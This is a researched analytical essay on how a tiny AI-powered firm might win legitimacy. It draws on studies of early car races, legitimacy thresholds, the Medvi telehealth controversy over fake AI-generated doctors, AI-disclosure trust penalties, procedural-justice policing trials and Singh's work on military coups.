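Races gave early American car makers an unusually direct way to win outsiders' acceptance by showing their competence. Around 1895 most people saw the car as a dangerous new invention and a toy for the rich, according to Maryland Smith's *Replication Study Spotlights Seminal 'Social Construction of Reputation' Findings* (2018). The earliest races were essentially tests of whether the cars could finish. Henry Ford later recalled that winning a race or setting a record was the best advertising for his Model B.

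Rao (1994), in *The Social Construction of Reputation*, used car industry records from 1895 to 1912 to test whether winning car contests helped firms survive. No specialised agency yet rated cars, so buyers had few other ways to compare them. Rao argued that each victory worked as a credential, and found that firms with more accumulated victories were less likely to fail.

Goldfarb, Zavyalova and Pillai (2018), in *Did victories in certification contests affect the survival of organizations…*, repeated the analysis and again found that winners were less likely to fail, even after controlling for more factors. But finishing second or third, or just taking part, was also associated with a lower risk of failure, and the data were too limited to separate these effects from the effect of winning. Perhaps entering a race made a firm look like a proper car maker, whatever its result. A Rice Business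 article on the replication raises a different possibility, that good cars and good managers explain both why firms entered races and why they survived.

If recognition caused survival, a victory should also have helped most when buyers were most uncertain, but neither Rao nor the replication found support for that. The connection between contests and survival is solid, but recognition is only a plausible, unproven cause. The races suggest that the twelve might look for a hard test that somebody else runs and that their future customers watch. Those customers would not care much whether a model had helped with the preparation, as long as the twelve passed.

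### What does a customer have to accept?

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished three ways a customer can accept a firm. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy with people who think it serves their interests, and moral legitimacy with people who think what it does is right. It has cognitive legitimacy when people find it easy to understand, or when they take it so much for granted that they hardly consider an alternative, as most people do with hospitals.

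The twelve-person company can earn pragmatic legitimacy fastest, because a hospital that saves money on payroll has a reason to approve of it. Moral legitimacy is harder to earn, since the nurses' union might object to software deciding overtime claims, however accurate or cheap it is. Cognitive legitimacy is harder still if the hospital's board can't work out what sort of company has twelve people and the output of a thousand. Suchman thought legitimacy gets harder to obtain and manipulate from pragmatic to moral to cognitive, but also lasts longer.

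In *Fools Rush In?* (1994), Howard Aldrich and Marlena Fiol argue that founders whose whole industry is new have to explain the activity itself before they can persuade anybody that they are good at it. They also need the public and officials to accept the activity as appropriate. Rindova and colleagues (2007), summarising later research, add that firms do better as their new industry gains legitimacy. Townsend and colleagues (2008) argue that ties to established institutions matter especially to young organisations that introduce new technologies or forms of organisation, and a tiny AI-based firm may do both.

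A newcomer's acceptance therefore depends partly on other newcomers. Hannan argued that as organisations of a new kind become more numerous, people get used to the kind, and each organisation becomes less likely to fail. Eventually there are so many that competition outweighs this benefit. Singh and Lumsden thought the evidence for this pattern was strong, particularly from labour unions and breweries, though early telephone companies seem to have hurt one another from the start. The sociologist Lynne Zucker objected that the researchers had counted organisations without observing legitimacy. If Hannan was right, the five-hundredth twelve-person payroll company will find hospitals much easier to convince than the first did, even if its software is no better. A scandal at one of the first few could presumably make it harder for all of them to gain acceptance.

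Organisations that openly pursue legitimacy also risk looking manipulative, as *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* warns. For example, a hospital may well trust a new company less after receiving forty glowing testimonials from it, even if all of them are real.

### The legitimacy threshold

Monica Zimmerman and Gerald Zeitz proposed in *Beyond Survival* (2002) that a new venture has to reach a threshold of legitimacy. Until it does, it struggles to get resources and will probably fail. Once past the threshold, it can use its legitimacy to get money, staff and customers, which bring more legitimacy. Suppose every hospital will buy software only from a supplier that already serves three hospitals. A supplier with two can't get a third, however good its software is, while a supplier with three can sell to all of them. The hospitals are in a coordination game like the shopkeepers',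 because a supplier is a safe choice for each hospital only if enough of the others choose it.

Researchers have not agreed on how to tell whether a particular firm has crossed the threshold, so the idea is hard to test. The smooth curve in Freeman, Carroll and Hannan's model is consistent with a threshold, because if firms cross at different ages, the average death rate will fall gradually even though each firm's own risk drops suddenly.

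Low costs could reduce the acceptance a firm needs to survive. Yang and Aldrich found that having revenue made no difference to a venture's survival, but earning more than it spent cut the death rate by about 65%. If a conventional payroll company needs fifty hospitals to cover its costs and the twelve need only four, the twelve could survive on a few customers willing to take a chance on them. But a hospital that insists on seeing ten years of accounts would still turn them away, and so might a bank if they asked for money to expand.

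## Can a tiny firm use AI to look established?

If every hospital wants a payroll supplier that already serves three hospitals, a firm that serves two could claim to serve three. If another hospital believes the claim and signs, it becomes true. With AI, the firm can fabricate a supporting case study, a photograph of a payroll manager and a testimonial within an afternoon. Whether this works depends on what the next hospital looks at and whether anyone there phones the supposed third client.

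### Symbols, stories and lies

Founders managed appearances long before AI. In *How entrepreneurs use symbolic management to acquire resources*, Zott and Huy (2007) followed British ventures for two years and found that founders obtained resources more easily if they performed symbolic actions, which draw attention to a meaning beyond their practical use. For example, a founder might rent a meeting room in an expensive part of London both to hold a meeting and to have the investor notice the address.

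Zott and Huy found that such actions can convey the founder's personal credibility (a framed degree, for example), professional organisation (a staff handbook), the venture's achievements (a prize) and the quality of its relationships (a well-known adviser). Founders who used a variety of these actions, often and skilfully, did better than those who didn't. But good founders may also be good at using symbols, so we can't tell from a field study like this how much the symbols contributed.

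A founder's story can also help a firm gain legitimacy. Lounsbury and Glynn (2001) argue in *Cultural entrepreneurship* that such a story gives a venture an identity that investors, competitors and consumers can accept as legitimate. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test this. Still, a hospital board might find a company easier to understand if it describes itself as "former payroll clerks who got tired of other people's mistakes" than as twelve people with the output of a thousand.

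All of this can be honest. Rutherford, Buller and Stebbins (2009), in *Ethical Considerations of the Legitimacy Lie*, discuss founders who go further and intentionally misrepresent facts such as their firm's size, age or clients. They argue that founders are tempted to do this because they need to reach the legitimacy threshold, and they use two common ethical frameworks to ask where the limits lie.

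In the earlier example, the hospital would bear the cost of such a lie. If a new firm claims to be four years old, the purchase looks like a gain of about 7,000 a year, when the hospital should expect to lose about 11,000. If the firm survives, nobody may ever notice the lie, and its founders will probably remember it as harmless.

### What AI can produce alone

Many signs of an established firm used to take money or staff to produce. AI has made some of them nearly free, but others still require someone outside the firm to act.

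| Sign | What AI can produce | What someone else has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Website and brochures | Almost everything | Nothing |
| Prompt, fluent correspondence | Almost everything | Nothing |
| Staff profiles | Names, faces and biographies | A licensing body lists the person |
| Testimonials | Text, photographs and video | A named customer confirms it |
| Press coverage | Articles that look like journalism | An independent editor publishes something |
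| Accounts | Spreadsheets and forecasts | An auditor examines and signs them |
| Track record | A written company history | Earlier customers vouch for several years' work |

AI has made even a doctor's face easy to fake. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* traces reports of AI-made doctors back to March 2025, when such videos were already promoting unproven supplements.

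Once everyone can afford a sign of reliability, it no longer helps buyers tell firms apart. Suppose half of all new payroll suppliers are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones but only 30% of the shaky ones have a polished website. Then 75% of the suppliers with polished websites are sound, so a hospital improves its odds by choosing one of them. If AI lets 90% of the shaky ones have a polished website too, that share falls to 50%, and the hospital would do as well picking a new supplier at random.

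This also hurts honest newcomers. The twelve may have a good product, but a good website no longer helps them prove it, so hospitals will rely more on audits, references and years in business, which old firms have plenty of. On the other hand, hospitals can use AI to check licences and addresses, which would help a new firm that has a few real credentials.

### Medvi

Medvi, an American telehealth company, is a good test because it was tiny and, by its own figures, very successful. It markets GLP-1 drugs, the class of weight-loss medicines that includes Wegovy. According to The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion company* (2026), Matthew Gallagher started it from his house in Los Angeles in two months, with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, which he used to write software and website copy, make advertisements and handle customer service. His brother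 is the only other employee, though Medvi also uses contractors and outside agencies.

*The New York Times* profiled Medvi on 2 April 2026. According to Telecare Aware's *NY Times' highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait*, the company reported $401 million in revenue, $65 million in profit and 250,000 customers for 2025. The more famous figure of $1.8 billion is a projection of sales for 2026, not a price anyone had paid for the company.

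The New York Times said it had verified Medvi's revenue and profit from the company's financial records, according to Buntz's *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (2026). Some readers remained doubtful, including a search-marketing specialist who thought the site had too little traffic for such sales. The reported revenue and customer count imply about $1,600 per customer, which is plausible at Medvi's prices. A press release, GlobeNewswire's *Is MEDVi a Trusted GLP-1 Supplier for 2026?* (2026), lists semaglutide at $179 for the first month and $299 for each refill, so a customer would spend $1,600 in a little under six months. Both figures could still be wrong, and an accountant commenting on LinkedIn recommended an audit.

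Much of Medvi's appearance was false or misleading. Gallagher acknowledged to the *Times* that the original site had AI-generated photographs and before-and-after weight-loss pictures taken from elsewhere online, with the faces swapped. A moving strip of media logos suggested that Bloomberg and the *Times* had covered Medvi when it had only advertised with them, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Sleaze at Scale*. At least one doctor listed on the site told Futurism that he had nothing to do with the company.

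On 3 April, Buntz's publication searched Meta's public ad library for "medvi" and found more than 5,000 active ads, many of them under the names of apparently invented doctors. The Facebook page of one "Dr. Robert Whitworth" was categorized as "Entertainment website" and listed a Montana address that doesn't seem to exist. Another ad ran under the name "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of the company's advertising came through affiliates, outside marketers who are paid for sending it customers.

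Other promotions resembled independent journalism. GlobeNewswire, which distributes press releases, carried *MEDVi GLP-1 Investigation* (2026) and *MEDVi GLP-1 Weight Loss Claims Evaluated* (2026). Both disclosed that purchases through their links might earn a commission. The second also said that "most trusted" was the company's own marketing language. A careful reader would learn this from the first paragraph, but someone skimming search results for a review might see only the headline.

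It is hard to say how many customers these appearances won. Price probably mattered a great deal, since brand-name GLP-1 drugs cost $1,300 to $1,500 a month without insurance, according to the January press release. Medvi also relied on two outside companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, to handle the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance, and licensed clinicians decided who got a prescription. The brothers could use AI to make a picture of a doctor, but they still needed these clinicians for valid prescriptions, because Medvi's own terms stated that it wasn't licensed to practise medicine.

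### What happened when people checked

On 20 February 2026, before the profile appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent Medvi a warning letter about its compounded drugs, which pharmacies prepare themselves and the FDA does not approve. According to Buntz, the FDA objected that the site falsely presented Medvi as the maker of the drugs, and that phrases such as "same active ingredient" as Wegovy wrongly implied official approval or evaluation. It warned that failure to correct the violations could lead to seizure or an injunction. The letter was one of 30 that Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* describes.

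Medvi replied publicly on 8 April. Gallagher said that the site in question, medvi.io, belonged to an affiliate using outdated copy, that Medvi's real address was medvi.org, and that his company had "never received a letter from the FDA". But the FDA had addressed the letter to Medvi, LLC at its Delaware address. Dupré reports in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* that medvi.org displayed the same Medvi-branded bottles in December 2025, the period the FDA's complaint covered. A working page on medvi.org still showed branded bottles after the reply. Medvi did not answer her questions about who the affiliate was or when it took over the site.

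The company also said it had only recently learned of ads with possibly AI-generated doctors, and had banned them. Five days earlier, Gallagher had defended such images on social media by comparing them to stock photographs. After Business Insider raised the matter with him, the number of active ads fell from over 5,000 to about 2,800. On 10 April, Medvi removed two real doctors from the site after Buntz's publication had asked them for comment. Medvi also faces a proposed class action in California, which accuses it of benefiting from affiliates' spam and seeks $1,000 for each unlawful email.

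Reporters quickly exposed the false signs by looking up an address, telephoning a doctor or comparing two websites, none of which took unusual skill. But the company had already made hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and in April it was claiming more than 500,000 patients on its homepage. Futurism had reported the altered photographs in May 2025, eleven months before the wider scandal, and Medvi kept growing. Most people buying a cheaper drug do not investigate the seller. A hospital choosing a payroll supplier would be more likely to ask for references, so the same methods would probably work much less well for the twelve.

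Courts can eventually make it very expensive for a firm to fake signs of legitimacy. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates (November 9 – 13, 2026)* (2026) describes a debt-collection business that allegedly posed as a law firm and took more than $20 million from consumers. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, obtained a court order freezing the business's assets and putting it under a receiver while the case continues. The allegations don't involve AI, and people can impersonate a law firm without it. But AI lets more people try, and regulators may not be able to bring cases any faster.

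### Should a firm admit that it uses AI?

Medvi disclosed in fine print at the bottom of its site that people in its ads might be "actors or AI portraying doctors". A firm has a reason to put such a notice where few customers will read it, because admitting to AI use can reduce trust.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. Participants judged people and organisations, including professors, analysts, designers and investment funds, that either disclosed using AI for a task or did not. They consistently had less trust in those that disclosed it. Disclosure lowered students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading by about 16%, investors' trust in a firm that used it in advertising by about 18%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer by about 20%.

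Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust largely to legitimacy. Participants saw using AI as a less proper way to do the job, and this judgement helped explain why they trusted the person less. A general dislike of algorithms did not fully account for the result. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory removed the penalty. However, trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it.

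This gives firms an incentive to keep quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the twelve would lose 10 customers by disclosing and 25 by being exposed. If the chance of exposure is *p*, they lose 25 × *p* customers on average by keeping quiet, which is fewer than 10 whenever *p* is below 40%. Real customers who feel deceived might sue as well as leave. But a firm that expects nobody to check has little commercial reason to be open, and honest firms may lose business to it.

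The penalty may fade as AI use becomes normal. If people distrust AI-assisted work because it seems improper, they should mind less once most of their colleagues work that way, just as few clients now object to accountants using spreadsheets. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller penalty among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, although it did not disappear. In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found in experiments that managers who rarely used AI were less willing to hire candidates who used it regularly, while managers who used it often tended to prefer such candidates.

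This is encouraging for the twelve, but it compares different people at a single point in time. Enthusiasts may have chosen AI because they already approved of it, and a reluctant manager whose employer makes her use it might not change her mind. To measure fading properly, researchers would have to repeat the same experiments on similar groups over several years.

The reaction to Medvi in April 2026 is more recent evidence, though only anecdotal. Gallagher had named the AI tools he used, and some people on LinkedIn congratulated him on building the company that way. Critics focused on invented doctors, altered images of patients and misleading claims about drugs. Similarly, 35 state attorneys general had complained to Meta in December 2025 about weight-loss ads with deceptive AI-generated photographs. Customers may well stop minding AI-written letters as AI becomes ordinary, but they would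 still have good reason to care whether the doctor recommending a drug exists.

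## Do people accept decisions because the procedure was fair?

Someone who distrusts Medvi can buy her drugs elsewhere, but a driver stopped by the police can't choose a different police force. Citizens often have to live with decisions they didn't ask for and that go against them. One explanation of why they accept them is procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority decides and treats people, rather than what it decides. If this is right, the twelve people with good AI systems have a promising way to win acceptance, since they could give everyone a patient hearing and a courteous, detailed reply at almost no cost.

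### Four elements of fair treatment

Researchers usually divide procedural justice into voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. Suppose a town council refuses a trader a licence for a market stall. She had voice if she could explain her case before the council decided. The council was neutral if it applied the same rules to her as to everyone else, and respectful if its clerk was polite and took her seriously. Its motives seem trustworthy if she believes it was trying to run a good market, not protect a councillor's cousin from competition.

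This research concerns the trader's own perception of fairness. A council could follow every rule and still seem biased to her, or it could seem fair to her while giving the cousin what he wants.

### From mock disputes to Chicago

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker used laboratory disputes to compare adversarial procedures, in which each side presents its own evidence, with inquisitorial ones, in which the decision-maker runs the investigation. Participants tended to think the adversarial procedures fairer and to be more satisfied with the verdict, even when they lost. A laboratory is useful here because the experimenter can change the procedure while keeping the verdict the same. But participants who lose a mock dispute don't suffer a real loss, such as losing a licence, and never have to deal with the judge again.

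Tom Tyler, a social psychologist, looked for the same pattern in ordinary life in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents. They asked what people thought of the police and courts, what contact they had had with either in the past year, and how often they broke everyday laws such as speed limits. A year later, they interviewed 804 of these people again, chosen at random.

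Tyler measured legitimacy by whether people felt obliged to obey the authorities and whether they supported them. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, define it similarly, as a sense of obligation together with trust and confidence. In Chicago, Tyler found that people who thought the authorities more legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after he controlled for how likely they thought punishment was. Their view of legitimacy was closely related to how fairly they thought the police or courts had treated them.

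The second interview let Tyler track changes in the same person, which a single survey can't do. But only 652 people in the first round and 291 in the second had the personal experience this part of the analysis needed. Tyler also had to rely on people's own reports of how law-abiding they were, and someone who respects the police may be more reluctant to admit to speeding.

Tyler distinguished legitimacy from personal morality as reasons to obey the law. During the Vietnam War, some Americans fought because they thought the government was entitled to send them, whatever they thought of the war, while others broke the law because they thought the war immoral. Both motives normally lead people to obey laws against drunk driving. If the twelve banned it, most people would probably comply even if they didn't think the twelve had any right to make laws. Obedience to a new tax would be much better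 evidence of legitimacy.

### Control or standing?

Thibaut and Walker thought that disputants wanted control over the result. People who let a judge decide can still influence the result by choosing what evidence the judge hears. On this account, a trader who applies for a licence values her hearing because it might get her the licence.

Tyler and others later added that people take fair treatment as a sign of their standing in a group. A police officer represents the community, so a driver treated rudely by one may conclude that the community doesn't think much of her. As MacQueen and Bradford (2015) summarise the theory in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, people are especially sensitive to fairness when the person with power represents a group they feel they belong to.

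If people mainly want control, the twelve can offer it by letting applicants correct errors and argue their case. As newcomers, they would find it harder to satisfy people who mainly want standing, because the trader can't learn what her town thinks of her from a kind letter written by twelve strangers.

In a thesis drawing on several randomised experiments with British and American participants, Posch found that procedural justice had its effect through people's personal sense of power, not through social identity. This is encouraging for the twelve, but a person can feel powerful without having any influence over a decision, and online participants have little reason to care about their standing with an experimenter.

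### Queensland and Scotland

Researchers in Queensland, Australia, tested the effect of fair treatment at roadside breath tests. Between December 2009 and June 2010, they randomly assigned 60 roadblocks to either normal practice or a longer script, according to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial*. The normal stop was brisk, and the breath test took less than 20 seconds. Officers using the longer script explained that they had chosen the driver at random, expressed concern about people getting hurt, asked for ideas about preventing crime and thanked the driver.

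The researchers handed out 21,000 questionnaires and got back 2,762, or 13.2%. Drivers who heard the longer script thought the police were fairer and were more satisfied with them. Of these drivers, 17.4% said the stop had changed how they thought about the police, compared with 12.5% of the others. The question didn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse.

Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012) report in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* that satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher in the script group. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random driver from that group would be more satisfied than a random driver from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference in reported compliance was smaller, at 0.07 standard deviations. The team randomised roadblocks rather than individual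 drivers, but used tests that treat each driver as independent, which can make small differences look more certain than they are.

MacQueen and Bradford tried to repeat the result in Scotland during a road safety campaign in December 2013 and January 2014. They grouped the country's 20 road policing units into pairs of similar units and randomly chose one from each pair. Officers in the chosen units received a checklist of points to cover in their own words and a leaflet to give to drivers. Of the 12,431 questionnaires the researchers issued before and after the change, only 816 came back.

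To allow for anything else that changed over Christmas, the researchers compared the trends in the two groups. Satisfaction rose by 0.12 on the study's scale in the units that carried on as usual and fell by 0.09 in the units with the checklist, so the estimated effect of the checklist was −0.09 − 0.12 = −0.21. The estimate for perceived fairness was similar, at −0.19. Both estimates were significant only at the 10% level, so by the usual 5% standard they could easily be due to chance. The estimates for legitimacy were also negative, but even less distinguishable from zero.

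The safest conclusion is that the checklist didn't help and might have done some harm. Scottish officers already explained themselves and tried to build rapport, and at least 80% of drivers gave positive answers to all but one of the questions about the stop, so there was much less room for improvement than in Queensland. MacQueen and Bradford also suspect that the checklist made the stops longer or the officers more stilted, but they had no measurements that could settle this.

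A group could use an AI system to cover every point on the Scottish checklist in a million replies, but drivers seem to have wanted more than the right sentences. If officers with years of experience can sound insincere when they work from a card, an automated letter that thanks a trader for her valuable time may not persuade her that anyone valued it.

### Training police in three American cities

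*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) tested a much stronger intervention. Half of the study's 28 officers took a five-day course in the four elements, with role-playing and a later refresher. The others had half a day of training on policing high-crime streets. The researchers chose 120 such streets, 40 each in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, and randomly assigned half of them to the officers who took the five-day course. The officers then patrolled for nine months.

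Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and recorded 508 interactions. Other researchers interviewed residents before and after the nine months. The table gives the differences between the two groups in standard deviations (SD), except where marked as percentages.

| Outcome | Source | Trained group compared with the other group | Statistically significant? |
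|---|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment overall | Observers | 0.39 SD higher | Yes |
| Disrespect by officers | Observers | 0.51 SD lower | Yes |
| Arrests | Police records | Over 60% lower | Yes |
| Recorded crime | Police records | 14% lower | Yes |
| Calls from the public about crime | Police records | 9% lower | No |
| Belief that police harass people on the street | Residents | 0.47 SD lower | Yes |
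| Belief that police use too much force | Residents | 0.34 SD lower | Yes |
| Perceived procedural justice | Residents | 0.10 SD higher | No |
| Police legitimacy on the street | Residents | 0.11 SD lower | No |
| Police legitimacy in the city | Residents | 0.11 SD higher | No |

The training clearly changed how officers behaved, and residents noticed less of the worst behaviour. But they did not come to see the police as more legitimate, or even as more procedurally fair in general. If the training reduced crime, it probably didn't do so by making residents see the police as more legitimate. The fall in crime is also less certain than the change in officers' behaviour, because the difference in crime was no longer significant in the six months after the trial, and calls from the public didn't fall significantly either.

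The trial could have missed a small effect on legitimacy. Researchers interviewed about seven residents per street, and the study was designed to detect differences of roughly 0.2 standard deviations or more. Trained officers also did only about half of the policing on their streets, so the same resident may have met both courteous and rude officers. Houston's final survey, conducted by telephone during the pandemic, reached only 109 people. Even so, the trial involved five days of training and nine months of patrols, more than most authorities could afford for every official, and any effect on legitimacy was too small to detect.

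### Has correlation been mistaken for cause?

Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep (who later worked on the three-city trial) raised this problem in a 2017 exchange in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, before the trial's results came out. They accepted that people who feel fairly treated by the police consistently see them as more legitimate and usually report obeying the law more. But they argued that nobody had shown that changing how police treat people would change what those people believe or how they behave.

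Seeing an authority as legitimate may lead people to see its procedures as fair, rather than the other way round. This is a form of the criticism that Trinkner and colleagues (2019) set out to explore in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*. Suppose officers treat 100 drivers identically. Fifty of the drivers already consider the police legitimate, and 40 of those call the stop fair. The other fifty don't, and only 20 of them call it fair. A survey would then find that 40 of the 60 drivers who thought the stop fair consider the police legitimate, or 67%, compared with 10 of the 40 who thought it unfair, or 25%. This strong correlation would arise without any difference in how the officers behaved.

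Tyler agreed that there had been few experiments on the subject in policing. But he argued that extensive research in social psychology and management made it plausible that police could raise perceived fairness, and that this was enough to proceed with reforms. Nagin and Telep responded that policymakers should be told plainly how weak the evidence was.

The three-city trial supports Tyler's claim that training can change how police behave, but it found no effect on legitimacy, as Nagin and Telep had warned. On legitimacy, I think their caution has held up better than Tyler's view, although it would be a poor reason to tolerate rude policing.

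In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), Nagin and Telep found newer evidence on training and community policing more encouraging, but they still doubted that a few meetings with officers could do much to change views people form over a lifetime from their families, communities and history. They also pointed out that laws against offences such as robbery have an enduring legitimacy of their own, so courteous treatment by the police is unlikely to dissuade many robbers.

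*The limits of procedural justice* adds that a tactic for winning compliance needs moral and legal scrutiny even if it works. This would matter if the twelve found a tone of voice that made people accept refusals. For example, a trader who wrongly loses her licence is worse off if a charming explanation stops her from appealing.

### When the right to decide is itself in dispute

The drivers in Queensland may have resented the breath test, but most of them presumably knew that the law let police carry it out. The studies in Scotland, Chicago and the three cities also dealt with established authorities. They show how people react to a fair or unfair officer, but not how they would react to fair treatment from someone in a uniform who had no established authority.

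People can think a procedure is fair without accepting that whoever runs it has the right to do so. Suppose the committee that seized the town's offices in the earlier example sets up an excellent tax tribunal. The shopkeeper gets a hearing, the tribunal cuts her bill from 100 to 80, and a clerk apologises for the mistake. She could sincerely call the hearing fair and still think the committee had no right to tax her.

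Stone and Mittelstadt argue that we should ask whether someone may hold a power before asking how fairly they use it. They warn that discussing only fairness can implicitly endorse whoever holds the power. Their argument is about moral justification rather than public belief, but the public may reason in a similar way. In experiments by Thaler and colleagues, for example, the German participants cared most about whether an organisation was the right kind for the task.

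Social media companies are perhaps the closest real example of private bodies trying to gain acceptance through procedure. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes how they wrote rules in legal language, hired professional decision-makers and offered appeals. Meta went furthest with its Oversight Board, which resembles a court and publishes reasoned opinions about what users may post. Abiri thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but can't justify a company having so much power over public speech. The argument is theoretical. It fits the continuing disputes over these companies, though critics might object just as much if the procedures were worse.

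A newcomer has one possible advantage. If people judge the police by a lifetime of experience, a few good encounters will hardly change their judgment, but a few could make up most of what they know about a new body. A trader whose only contact with the twelve was a fair hearing has no bad memories of them. But she has learned all her life that licences come from the council, and that belief counts against anyone else who issues them.

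Results may also matter more where the existing authorities perform badly. MacQueen and Bradford mention an exception to the usual pattern in some developing countries, where research suggests that police effectiveness may be relatively more important than procedural fairness. If the old council took two years to issue a licence and the twelve take two days, traders may start using the new licences without caring much about the hearing.

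Fair procedures could still help indirectly. Even people who think the committee is wrongful may take a dispute to its tribunal to avoid a fight, and their neighbours will see them do it. This can build validity, the belief that others accept an authority, without changing anyone's private opinion. But the tribunal would have to attract people who could have taken their cases elsewhere, because if the committee's enforcers compel everyone to attend, attendance shows only that the enforcers are effective.

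### What changes when an AI system decides?

AI can supply some of the four elements more easily than an office of clerks can. A trader can explain her case to it for as long as she likes, at any hour and in her own language. It can also apply the same rule to every application, although that rule can still be biased. Trustworthy motives are harder to supply, because the trader has to judge the people who chose the rule, and they may never speak to her.

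People may also object to AI having any role in the decision. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, for example, students had less trust in a professor who admitted using AI for grading. But a student who trusts the professor less can still accept the grade, and probably will if it is an A.

The outcome therefore seriously complicates measuring acceptance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system approves 90% of applications, and that 95% of successful applicants but only 20% of unsuccessful ones call the process fair. Overall, 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5% call it fair. If the system starts approving 95% of applications and nothing else changes, the figure rises to about 91%, though the procedure is no fairer than before. A newly empowered group could therefore raise its ratings by approving more applications, at least until it ran out of money or market stalls to hand out.

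A useful experiment would compare people who got the same result, focusing mainly on those who lost. It would also separately vary who decided, whether the applicant received reasons and whether she could appeal. Otherwise people might appear to prefer human officials when they actually want someone to argue with.

Giving reasons is difficult with modern AI systems. Abiri notes that the calculations can be too complex for people to follow, and that companies can keep the details secret to protect their business. Either way, the trader may see a correct decision as arbitrary. Abiri suggests publishing stable principles for the whole system, sending people short, plain letters about important decisions, and giving them a predictable way to have those decisions reviewed. The proposals are sensible, but Abiri relies on Tyler's research for the claim that explanations make people more willing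 to accept bad news. Nagin and Telep's criticism therefore applies to this claim too, and the Scottish leaflet shows that a clearly written explanation may achieve nothing.

A human reviewer could help for either of the reasons psychologists have given for why people value voice. If the trader wants control, the reviewer must be able to overturn the decision, and one who approves everything the system proposes would soon be no use to her. If she wants standing, it may help that a person from her own town took the time to listen, even if the answer is still no. These predictions come from research on human officials, and people might react differently to a reviewer who seems to be apologising for a machine.

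A reviewer with a recognised office might also give the decision some authority. If a council officer examined the file and signed it, the trader could regard a refusal as the council's. Albania's Constitutional Court similarly insisted that responsibility stays with whoever the law gave it to. But if the officer signs after spending ten seconds on each file and the local newspaper reports it, the trader will have good reason to think the council has given its job away.

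Real review takes a lot of human time. If the twelve's system decides a million applications a year and 2% of applicants appeal, that makes 20,000 appeals. At half an hour each, they would take 10,000 hours, about half of the twelve's combined working hours for the year. The group could let the AI decide the appeals as well, but an applicant who objects to a machine deciding her case is unlikely to be satisfied if the AI upholds its own decision. Otherwise the group would have to find outside reviewers whose judgement the town already respects, and those reviewers could refuse to serve.

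## How do soldiers and officials choose whom to obey when power is disputed?

An army officer who hears that someone has overthrown the government has to take a side before anyone knows who has won, and the wrong choice could put him in prison or get his soldiers killed. He may care more about what other officers will do than about who has the right to command, though Weber thought a ruler depends on a staff who believe in that right.

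Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, argues this in *Seizing Power* (2014). He collected data on 471 military coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. According to a review in Good Authority, he also used hundreds of hours of interviews to examine seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981.

### Joining the likely winner

Most of the Ghanaian officers who spoke to Singh chose the side in a coup that they thought would win, partly for their own sake and partly for their soldiers', according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). They said their political beliefs had little to do with the choice, so Singh rejects the common scholarly view of a coup as a violent kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Singh also rejects the other common view, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, because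 both sides want to run the same country afterwards and so are reluctant to use all the force they have.

Officers also fear starting a civil war. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh describes officers who favored one side but backed the other because it seemed to be winning and they thought stability mattered more than their own politics.

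Plotters therefore try to "make a fact". Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, explains that they bluff other officers into believing that most of the army has already joined. Officers who believe this join too, which makes the claim true.

Interviews are a weak guide to motive, though. An officer who joined the winners out of fear or ambition might prefer to say that he wanted to avoid bloodshed. Singh himself told Democracy Paradox that he couldn't determine plotters' motives even from six-hour interviews, and the same doubt applies to the motives of officers who went along with them.

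### A small coordination game

Suppose a colonel must join or resist a coup that he thinks will succeed with probability *p*. Being on the winning side is worth 1 to him, and being on the losing side is worth −4, which covers both the likely punishment and the knowledge that he made soldiers fight one another for nothing. If he thinks the government is legitimate, resisting is worth an extra *b* to him, whoever wins.

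Joining: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−4) = 5*p* − 4

Resisting: *p* × (−4) + (1 − *p*) × 1 + *b* = 1 − 5*p* + *b*

A colonel does better to join a coup when 5*p* − 4 is greater than 1 − 5*p* + *b*, where *p* is the chance he gives the coup of succeeding and *b* is the value he places on resisting for the sake of a government he thinks rightful. That is, he joins when *p* is above 0.5 + *b*/10. A colonel who doesn't care who governs has a *b* of 0, so he joins once he thinks the coup is more likely than not to succeed. For a loyal colonel with a *b* of 2, the threshold is 0.7. At a *p* of 0.6, the indifferent colonel joins and the loyal one resists. At 0.8 they both join, though the loyal colonel still believes that the government is rightful. He would need a *b* of at least 5 to resist a coup that he knew would succeed.

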